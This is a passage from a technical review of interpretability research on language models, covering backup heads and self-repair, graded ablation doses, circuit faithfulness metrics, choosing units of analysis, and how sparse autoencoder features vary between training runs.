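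$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup u}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_u\big)$$

Here $u$ is the candidate, $S$ is the set of main components, and $z$ is the list of logits after removing the components in the subscript, with $z_0$ for the intact model. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change, which is right because it doesn't affect the softmax output.

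A head scores zero if it never matters or if it matters equally in both conditions. A backup head scores high because its effect grows once the other components are removed. The score also includes interactions of every order between the candidate and the removed set. If any one of three components is enough, the score would detect this as long as the researcher removed the other two first. Pairwise tests miss this case.

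Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements on the intact model cannot do this job. Their argument works with a network whose score for the right answer is

$$\text{score} = q + (1-q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 while the main component is present and 0 once it is gone, and $b$ is the activity of a backup, here 1. Another component, N, also has an activity of 1 but does not appear in the formula. In the intact network, $b$ is multiplied by zero. The backup and N therefore have the same activity, the output is equally insensitive to both, and removing either one does nothing. Without the main component the score is simply $b$, so removing the backup now costs a full point, while removing N still costs nothing.

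To test the method, the researchers ranked the 141 heads and checked how high the eight known backups placed. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard method using only the intact model scored 0.665 by estimating each head's importance from gradients. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model scored 0.603.

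At a score of 0.941, about eight other heads still rank above a typical backup, and only four of the method's top eight were known backups. Some of the other four may be unlisted backups, since holding the method's top eight at their intact outputs did more damage than holding the known eight. The ranking also depended on which heads the researchers removed. The score fell to about 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the model about as much.

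The proof covers only facts about one component at a time, and the intact model contains other evidence. Ranking heads by how closely their output size correlates with that of the name movers scored 0.93 without any ablation. Part of that success came from favouring late layers, where all the backups are. Among heads in the last three layers, this ranking scored 0.776, compared with 0.909 for conditional co-ablation. A researcher who knows that name movers attend to "Mary" can also look for other heads that do so, a method that scored 0.96 over the whole model.

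The method's advantage is less clear outside this circuit. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers removed the main induction heads along with ten more chosen by the method. On average, this did 6.7 times as much damage as removing the induction heads and ten random heads. When the ten heads were instead chosen by the best gradient method, which did not use the damaged model, the figure was 6.9.

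### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components that seem to step in when an earlier one fails were already opposing it in the intact model. Removing the earlier component removes what they were opposing, and the result looks like repair.

They asked four chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. The researchers called these the core and adjusted their activity in steps instead of deleting it. If $a$ is a core neuron's activity on a statement, $a'$ is its activity on the partner, and $v$ is the value that the researcher gives it, the dose is

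$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. A dose of 1 leaves these values unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between them, and a dose of −1 swaps them, so the neuron has an activity of 2 on the true statement and 6 on the false one.

| Value the researcher sets | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
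|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | 2 |

Zeroing this neuron sends a signal for "false" twice as strong as a false statement would normally produce, instead of removing the signal. This happens whichever statement the model is reading. Mean ablation gives a dose closer to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 on individual prompts. For one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

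At each dose, the researchers measured what a later component contributed. They replaced its activity with its value on the partner statement, with the partner's core adjusted in the mirror-image way, and recorded how much of the margin for the correct verdict disappeared. Between doses of −1 and 1, they propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\,\lambda$$

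The constant "own" is what the component contributes at dose 0, and the slope $\gamma$ is its fixed coupling to the core. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line for true statements has a constant of −0.33 and a slope of −0.73. The neuron lowers the margin by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 at dose 0, but raises it by 0.40 at dose −1. An ablation that happened to bring the dose near −1 would make the neuron look like a backup for the verdict.

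Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and other directions that come after the core and write words related to truth or falsity. They count 68 as following the law, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. To qualify, a direction needed a slope reliably different from zero, so the count is little evidence that the lines are straight. A separate test used the lines to predict responses at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, which were not used in the fit. The predictions accounted for 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A gently curved line predicted those responses better, so the evidence supports a smooth response but not an exactly straight one.

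The slopes also reflect the network's wiring. Components whose input weights line up with the core's output tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The weights did not show whether a slope was positive or negative.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, well below the earlier estimate of 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, while replacing a neuron's activity with its value on another prompt may not.

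The researchers then studied GPT-2 small's choice between "Mary" and "John", using two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all as counterweights. One negative name mover, head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), had a slope of −0.89, and the next steepest slope was −0.13.

### Did the backups wake up?

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the name movers fail, while Ahmad and colleagues say that no dormant component switches on. Complete removal cannot show which description is right. In an invented example, a head contributes 2 points to a margin. One later component contributes 1 point minus half of whatever the head contributes, and another contributes nothing until the head's contribution falls to zero. Both components contribute nothing while the head is intact and start contributing when it is removed.

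| Head's contribution | Component with a fixed slope | Component that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Conditional co-ablation compares only the first and last rows, where the two components are identical, so both would count as dormant backups.

The rows in between favour a gradual increase. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers by a quarter at a time, the size of the backups' output grew by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, which is almost exactly a straight line with no sign of a threshold. But these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, so they could rise smoothly even if each head switched on abruptly at a different point on each prompt. The fits by Ahmad and colleagues have the same weakness, because each point averages several hundred prompt pairs. This averaging is also why the fits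 do not yet explain the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found.

"Opposition" is also a poor description of the backups. The eight heads directly add 0.57 to the margin for "Mary" in the intact model, and removing one of them lowers the margin by about 0.05 on average. A component with a negative slope can still help if its constant is large enough. "Opposition" is a much better description of the negative name mover with the steep slope. "Dormant" is also an exaggeration, since the backups already contribute to the margin in the intact model.

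The two studies disagree about the sixth head in layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found that its slope was too small to distinguish from zero, although it did qualify as a backup when they changed the reference point. One team zeroed three name movers and measured the head's direct effect, while the other swapped the values of two and measured its total effect. The disagreement may be due more to these differences in method than to the head itself, and no one has yet measured both effects using the same procedure.

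Dose curves for single heads on single prompts would show whether the smooth averages hide abrupt switches. Making the name movers' signal stronger than normal would also help. If the coupling is always present, the backups should then contribute less than usual, but if they respond only to failure, their contribution should not change. Ahmad and colleagues tested eight doses, but none above 1.

On current evidence, a graded response that exists before the ablation better explains most of what researchers have called self-repair. Conditional co-ablation is just as useful either way, because it can find components whose role grows after a removal.

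### Where redundancy comes from

Neither account explains why training produces components that overlap in this way. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trace this overlap to the structure of the training data. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences made up of segments. Each sequence had a hidden variable, something like a topic, and each segment had its own hidden variable. The last token of a segment depended on both variables, and every earlier segment gave some evidence about the topic. In a comparison dataset with the same layout and similar token statistics, each segment's last token depended only on that segment.

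When the researchers removed single heads, later layers compensated clearly in models trained on the hierarchical data and hardly at all in the others. The difference was weak when the researchers removed whole layers. In a larger experiment, a model trained on text from an artificial grammar compensated even more than OLMo-1B, which was trained on ordinary text. A model trained on sequences in which each token depended only on the few before it did not compensate.

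The explanation is plausible, because if a model can infer the same fact from several places in a text, training might produce several mechanisms for inferring it. However, the hierarchical data differed from the flat data both in having levels and in spreading evidence about one thing over many positions. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchy is necessary, but a dataset that repeated the evidence without levels might produce the same redundancy.

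Some behaviours seem to have no backup circuit. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models choose between living and non-living continuations. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" for one like "storm". They found a circuit for this choice in each model, deleted it and searched the remaining connections for another. The best replacement restored less than 0.05% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best replacement restored at most 6%.

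Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections. Their ablation method also made it hard for a backup to succeed. They replaced the activity on each connection with its value on the opposite prompt (a dose of −1), so a backup would have had to overcome a wrong signal as well as replace a missing one. In addition, one of the most important connections carries the input into the first MLP block. Later components probably need that block's output, and if so, cutting the connection would disable any backups along with the main circuit. In the task with Mary and John, by contrast, information about the names could still reach the backups.

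### Sudden and lasting removal

After damaging a brain region, biologists can wait for the rest of the brain to adjust, which an ordinary ablation of an AI model doesn't allow. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, while permanently destroying it caused only a passing disturbance. They attribute the difference to downstream circuits, which sudden silencing disrupts but which have time to recover after permanent damage. The effects of sudden silencing therefore reflect more than the loss of the region's own function.

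An ablation in a language model resembles the sudden silencing because the weights stay fixed, so later layers cannot learn to handle the unfamiliar input. Self-repair differs from the bird's recovery because it happens within a single forward pass, without learning. The errors are also opposite, since silencing makes the song region look more important than the lasting damage does, while self-repair makes the name movers look less important than their direct contribution suggests.

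The nearest equivalent of permanent damage would be to remove a component and then train the model a little more. Researchers removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 in this way. Such an experiment shows what a network can learn to do without, but not what the component did before its removal.

### What an ablation licenses

If ablating a component makes a behaviour worse, the model depended on something in that component's output, at least for those prompts and that replacement value. To support a claim about the component's role, a researcher has to predict a more specific effect, such as which later attention heads will attend to different words. Varying the size of the change also helps, because damage that appears only when the component's output is outside its normal range is weak evidence about ordinary use.

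If removing a component changes the output little or not at all, the researcher can compare that change with the component's direct contribution. A large gap between them is a sign of self-repair. The researcher can then hold later components at the outputs they had before the removal to measure how much of the gap comes from their response to it.

The effect of removing a component can differ from the amount it contributes. In GPT-2 small, the name movers contribute 2.52 points to the margin, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28. Their contribution helps explain how the model picks "Mary", while the effect of removing them matters to someone who wants to stop it from doing so.

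That second purpose is common in safety work, where a developer may want to remove a harmful ability by disabling the components behind it. Even a good explanation of the intact model may leave out the backups, so the developer has to test the altered model and search it again for components that have become important. Even then, the result applies only to the prompts they tried, and further training could bring the ability back.

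## Does a circuit work the same way without the rest of the network?

Removing a component tests whether a model needs it. The opposite experiment tests whether a proposed circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, by keeping the circuit and replacing the output of everything else. If the behaviour persists, researchers call the circuit faithful and often conclude that they have found the mechanism. But the replacements change the inputs to the circuit's components, so those components may compute something different from what they compute in the intact model.

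### The Greater-Than circuit

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, scored GPT-2 small by adding the probabilities of later years and subtracting the probabilities of the other years. The intact model's average score is 81.7%. Their proposed circuit contains seven attention heads, which find the start year and pass it to the end of the prompt, and the last four MLP blocks, which raise the scores of later years.

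To test the circuit, they ran the model on the real prompt but replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from a prompt containing 1701 instead of 1732. This replacement activity favours any year after 01, which makes wrong answers more likely. The score was still 72.7%, about 89% of the intact model's score.

### Two ways to score a circuit

That percentage is one measure of faithfulness. Arora and colleagues use a version that also allows for how well the model does with everything ablated:

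$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is average performance, $M$ is the intact model, $C$ is the circuit with every other component fixed at its average output, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component fixed at its average output. A perfect circuit scores 1.

Another common score compares all the probabilities that the intact model and the circuit give to possible next tokens. For a circuit $S$, it is

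$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p_M(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $p_M(y \mid x)$ is the intact model's probability for token $y$ after prompt $x$, $p_S(y \mid x)$ is the circuit's, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over prompts. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart, so the minus sign makes a higher score better.

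Similar probabilities do not guarantee the same answer. In this invented case, the model chooses only between two names:

| | "Mary" | "John" | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 55% | 45% | 0 |
| Circuit 1 | 90% | 10% | −0.41 |
| Circuit 2 | 48% | 52% | −0.01 |

Circuit 2 scores far better, although only circuit 1 gives the intact model's answer.

### How replacements change a circuit's inputs

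A circuit shares the residual stream with the rest of the network, so replacing the other components' output changes the circuit's input. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion.

Suppose two neurons both raise the score of the right answer. Neuron A receives a signal of 3 from inside the circuit and a signal $c$ from outside it, and outputs $\max(0,\ 3 + c - 4)$. Neuron B always contributes 1, regardless of $c$.

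| Source of the outside signal | c | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average over many prompts | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| One other prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the intact model, A contributes twice as much as B. A researcher who could keep only one would choose A under mean ablation but B under zero ablation. Under resample ablation, the choice would depend on which prompt supplied the signal.

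### An earlier warning about ablation methods

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that such choices can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. They list six choices, including the replacement value, whether to replace whole components or single connections, and whether to do so at every token. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. The indirect-object circuit originally scored 87%, but other reasonable combinations gave it scores below 0% and above 100%.

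Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the result. Suppose the intact model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's margins are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely in Miller and colleagues' tests, so a good average partly reflected scores that were too high cancelling out others that were too low.

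One of their examples suggests that no single ablation method is correct. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Resampling leaves that information in place, so the circuit can omit the connection, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues judged them against the correct circuit for the kind of ablation the methods used.

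The choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task. A circuit tested with zero ablation must contain everything the model needs to name Mary, including whatever makes it produce a name at all, while one tested with mean ablation over similar sentences needs only the parts that pick the right name.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

If faithfulness depends on the ablation, researchers may also choose the wrong circuit because of it. Geng and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks. Four have published circuits in language models: Greater-Than, the indirect-object task, completing a Python function's documentation, and forming acronyms. The other ten use small networks that researchers built to contain a known mechanism.

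They compared circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would usually preserve more behaviour. For each circuit, they measured KL faithfulness $F$ on 100 prompts. They then used 100 different prompts for a behavioural test, $Q$, which is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model, mistakes included. (For Greater-Than, $Q$ is the share of answers that are later than the start year.) If circuit B is better on the behavioural test and circuit W is worse, faithfulness misranks the pair when

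$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

In one experiment, researchers edited known circuits, replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit. No search method was involved, so any misranking came from the evaluation. On Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits under resampling, 6.2% under mean ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation, which is worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did on average 25.5 percentage points worse on the behavioural test. But zero ablation was more reliable than mean ablation on the indirect-object task, where it misranked 19.5% of pairs, compared with 24.7% under mean ablation.

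Geng and colleagues then compared circuits found by four automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks the effect. EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and EAP-IG refines that estimate. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep by optimisation. The table gives results for the four language-model tasks.

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero | Average behavioural loss in misranked pairs, resampling |
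|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Changing the score did not help much. Pooled across the methods, the rate under resampling was 18.0% for KL, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference.

The losses under resampling were mostly small, with a median of 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. Each circuit ran on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Some of these pairs might change order on another set of prompts. EAP-IG had the highest misranking rate, but its circuits averaged 98.1% on the indirect-object task and 99.7% on Greater-Than, so the differences between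 them were small. Zero ablation led to more serious errors, and 506 of its 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least 5 points.

### Is the behavioural test a fair judge?

The behavioural test also replaces everything outside the circuit, always by resampling, so it cannot show how the circuit works in its normal surroundings. Restoring those surroundings would not help, because the full network would then be running as usual, and any circuit would reproduce the model's answers perfectly.

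The 53.4% misranking rate for Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling favour different circuits. Calling zero ablation wrong assumes that resampling is right. When the faithfulness score also uses resampling, both measurements distort the context in the same way, so their disagreement must come from using different prompts or from comparing probabilities instead of answers, as in the Mary and John example.

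Some evidence suggests that the behavioural test tracks real mechanisms. The ten known mechanisms scored between 97.3% and 100% on it, and the published indirect-object circuit scored 99%. When Geng and colleagues replaced 75% of that circuit, the average score fell to 47.7%. But the published circuit for Python documentation scored only 34%, and the test cannot distinguish an incomplete circuit from one that is just sensitive to resampling. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit could match the model's answers without using its mechanism.

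To test whether context distortion contributes to the errors, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the automatic searches. In each pair, the behavioural loss was at least half a point and the faithfulness error appeared on both sets of prompts. They recorded the intact model's signals on each prompt and restored some of them in place of the replacements, leaving both circuits unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals on one set of prompts, then checked the successful ones on the other set. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the error on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

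The result shows that a small part of the context can decide which circuit scores higher, but it is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors. The researchers ran no matched random controls, and over 50 attempts a close ranking could flip by chance, although the check on new prompts makes this less likely. Applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs would show how often it makes a correct ranking wrong. The restored signals may also carry information about the answer that the circuit cannot compute, so restoration cannot serve as a new faithfulness score.

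### Testing a circuit in its normal surroundings

Researchers can preserve more of the context by changing only the circuit. Hanna and colleagues also did this for Greater-Than, giving the circuit signals from the 1701 prompt while the rest of the model received the real prompt. The score fell from 81.7% to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. This is strong evidence that the intact model relies on the circuit, but the drop exaggerates that reliance because the circuit supplied a wrong year instead of just failing to supply the right one.

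*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes scoring circuits on this kind of removal as well as on faithfulness, since the model may hardly depend on a faithful circuit. A circuit gets no extra credit if removing it does more damage than replacing every candidate component. Self-repair can still make an important circuit look unnecessary. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit's results on both tests with those of random sets of components of the same size, and checking that removing the circuit does not affect other behaviours. They report that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once.

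A narrower test changes only one path through the network. Hanna and colleagues altered what one MLP block sent directly to the final scores, while the next layer still received the block's normal output. Almost everything in the network computed as usual, so the effect on the scores came from that path. But this kind of test gives little evidence about whether the paths together form a working circuit.

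Even a small change can produce activity that never occurs in the model's normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example in which two neurons' natural activity for one kind of input fills a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later components, but it may activate a dormant pathway, as in Makelov and colleagues' number-copying network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

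Another approach is to require that a circuit work in many altered contexts instead of one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that can prove facts about a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. Their condition for a circuit $C$ in a network $G$ is

$$\lVert f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f_G(x)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha$$

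where $f_G(x)$ is the intact network's output on input $x$, $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ is the circuit's output when everything else has the activity $\alpha$, and $\delta$ is the permitted error. The values of $\alpha$ include all the activity that any input in a chosen region can produce. In tests on image networks, extremely small changes were enough to break circuits that ordinary sampling had found. A circuit that meets the condition cannot owe its score to a lucky choice of replacement within that region, but the proof does not extend beyond it.

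### What a faithful circuit supports

Hanna and colleagues' result supports the claim that the circuit can carry the start year to the end of the sentence and use it to favour later years, even when the rest of GPT-2 is responding to 1701. Anything the two prompts have in common, such as the need for a year to come next, may still come from outside the circuit. The claim also covers only the average over prompts built from this one sentence template.

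*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that such averages can hide failures on individual inputs. Reporting results on the worst prompts along with the average would expose some of these failures. The paper also warns that keeping all of a component's outgoing connections is a weaker test than keeping only those in the proposed circuit.

Another circuit may be just as faithful as the one researchers found. High faithfulness also doesn't establish that the intact model depends on the circuit, and the Greater-Than study showed this dependence only through the reverse experiment. When two circuits of the same size have close scores, researchers have little reason to prefer the higher-scoring one unless it still scores higher on new prompts and with other kinds of replacement.

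## Are neurons, features or whole layers the right size of part?

Researchers must decide what circuits are made of before they can compare them. The indirect-object circuit consists of attention heads, the Greater-Than circuit includes both heads and whole MLP blocks, and Anthropic's attribution graphs consist mostly of features. This choice limits what researchers can find. For example, a search over whole MLP blocks cannot show that two tasks use different neurons inside the same block.

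Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units. They cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still identify the details of a task from the population's activity after excluding every neuron that was selective by itself. Anyone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed that information.

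### Circuits at two sizes

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two sizes of unit in five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They extracted every circuit twice, once from attention heads and MLP blocks and once from single MLP neurons. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks in total, and roughly 230,000 to 350,000 neurons.

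For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

where $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$, $S$ is the task's circuit and $n$ is the number of examples. If an example's circuit has 20 components and 18 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 90%.

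A circuit that recurs in every example of a task may also recur in every other task. To check for this, Li and Subramani set each circuit's activity to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task. The specificity gap for task A is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A(A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A(B)$$

where $\Delta_A(B)$ is the accuracy that the model loses on task A without task B's circuit. Suppose a model loses 60 points on addition without its addition circuit, and an average of 55 points without the circuit for one of the other tasks. The gap is 5 points, so the addition circuit matters hardly more to addition than the others do.

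| Units | Discovery method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Li and Subramani found that circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples but not specific to a task, while circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but not consistent across examples. They saw the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

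The result for the larger units partly reflects how few MLP blocks there are to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components, and each example's circuit is limited to 24 components, nearly all of which are MLP blocks when EAP-IG selects them. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, so the circuits for different tasks could differ very little. Removing almost every MLP block also presumably ruins the model for any task, so a large gap would be unlikely. However, attention heads make up more than half of the EAP-IG circuits in the Llama and Qwen models, and the gap there was still only −0.6 to 2.7 points. With RelP, the gap was about 13 points in each of the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

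In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Almost any task may need these components, in which case the overlap reflects how the model works rather than a flaw in the search. But some larger components seem specific to a task. When Li and Subramani removed only the addition circuit's components that were not also in another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

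Neuron circuits have a recurring core despite their low reuse. In Gemma 2 2B, where average reuse was 9.4%, an example's circuit contains about 24,000 neurons and a task's circuit about 2,200. If each example had drawn its neurons at random, practically none would have appeared in half of the examples. The specificity gap measures the effect of removing this core. But the core depends on the cutoff. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in 85% of examples instead of half, reuse fell to almost zero.

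### Two methods that disagree

Like EAP-IG, RelP (relevance patching) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each unit. EAP-IG averages the gradients over several inputs between the clean and corrupted prompts, while RelP modifies the gradient calculation, for instance by treating attention patterns and normalisation as fixed.

The two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Li and Subramani also measured the overlap between circuits, which is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 for heads and MLP blocks, so changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. If the circuits are the same size, an overlap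 of 0.23 means they share about 37% of their units, and 0.56 means about 72%.

Both methods could be partly right. EAP-IG estimates the effect of noising, while this version of RelP estimates the effect of denoising, and the two can identify different components. The contrast between large and small units appears with both methods, so it does not depend on which is better, but a claim that a particular head belongs to a task's circuit may well depend on that.

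### What a sparse autoencoder finds

Neither heads nor neurons need to be the units that a model computes with, particularly if it stores more features than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn better units from the model's activity. It is a small network that takes in a vector $h$, such as the residual stream at one layer, converts it into a much longer list of feature activities $z$, and uses these to rebuild the original vector:

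$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the activities to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat{h}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha R(z)$$

where $R$ is a penalty for having many active features and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest activities. Researchers then label each feature from the texts that activate it, as they do with neurons.

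Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether such features could be the basic parts of a model's representations. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. Researchers choose the number of features, and a known problem is that a larger autoencoder often splits a feature into narrower ones. For example, a feature for base64 text split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

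Leask and colleagues tested whether larger autoencoders only add detail, which would make splitting harmless. They inserted single features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller autoencoder lacked, so its set of features was incomplete. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information already there, and these had to replace existing features rather than be added to them.

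The features in the larger sets were not atomic either. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could learn one feature for each colour and each shape, six in all, and use two of them for a blue square. One with room for nine could learn a feature for every combination and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature version, although "blue" and "square" are the simpler parts. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. A second autoencoder could find readable pieces that the model doesn't use, but that is less likely here because the pieces resembled features that smaller autoencoders had learned directly from the model's activity.

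Sparsity also causes absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose one feature represents words that begin with S and another represents the word "short". Both should be active on "short". The autoencoder can use one active feature instead of two by adding the "begins with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive. The general feature then has exceptions that its label omits, and a researcher who removed it would wrongly expect the model to lose the information about the first letter of "short".

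Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They suggest trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

### Features that change between training runs

Even at a fixed size, training the same autoencoder again gives a partly different set of features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if its cosine similarity with some feature in that run was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

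The unstable features were rarer, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Their labels described word fragments more often, and phrases less often, than the labels of stable features did. Further training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. An older design, which penalises activity instead of keeping the 64 largest values, had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the model's activity less accurately.

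An unstable feature need not be noise. In an invented example, one run describes a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run uses

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

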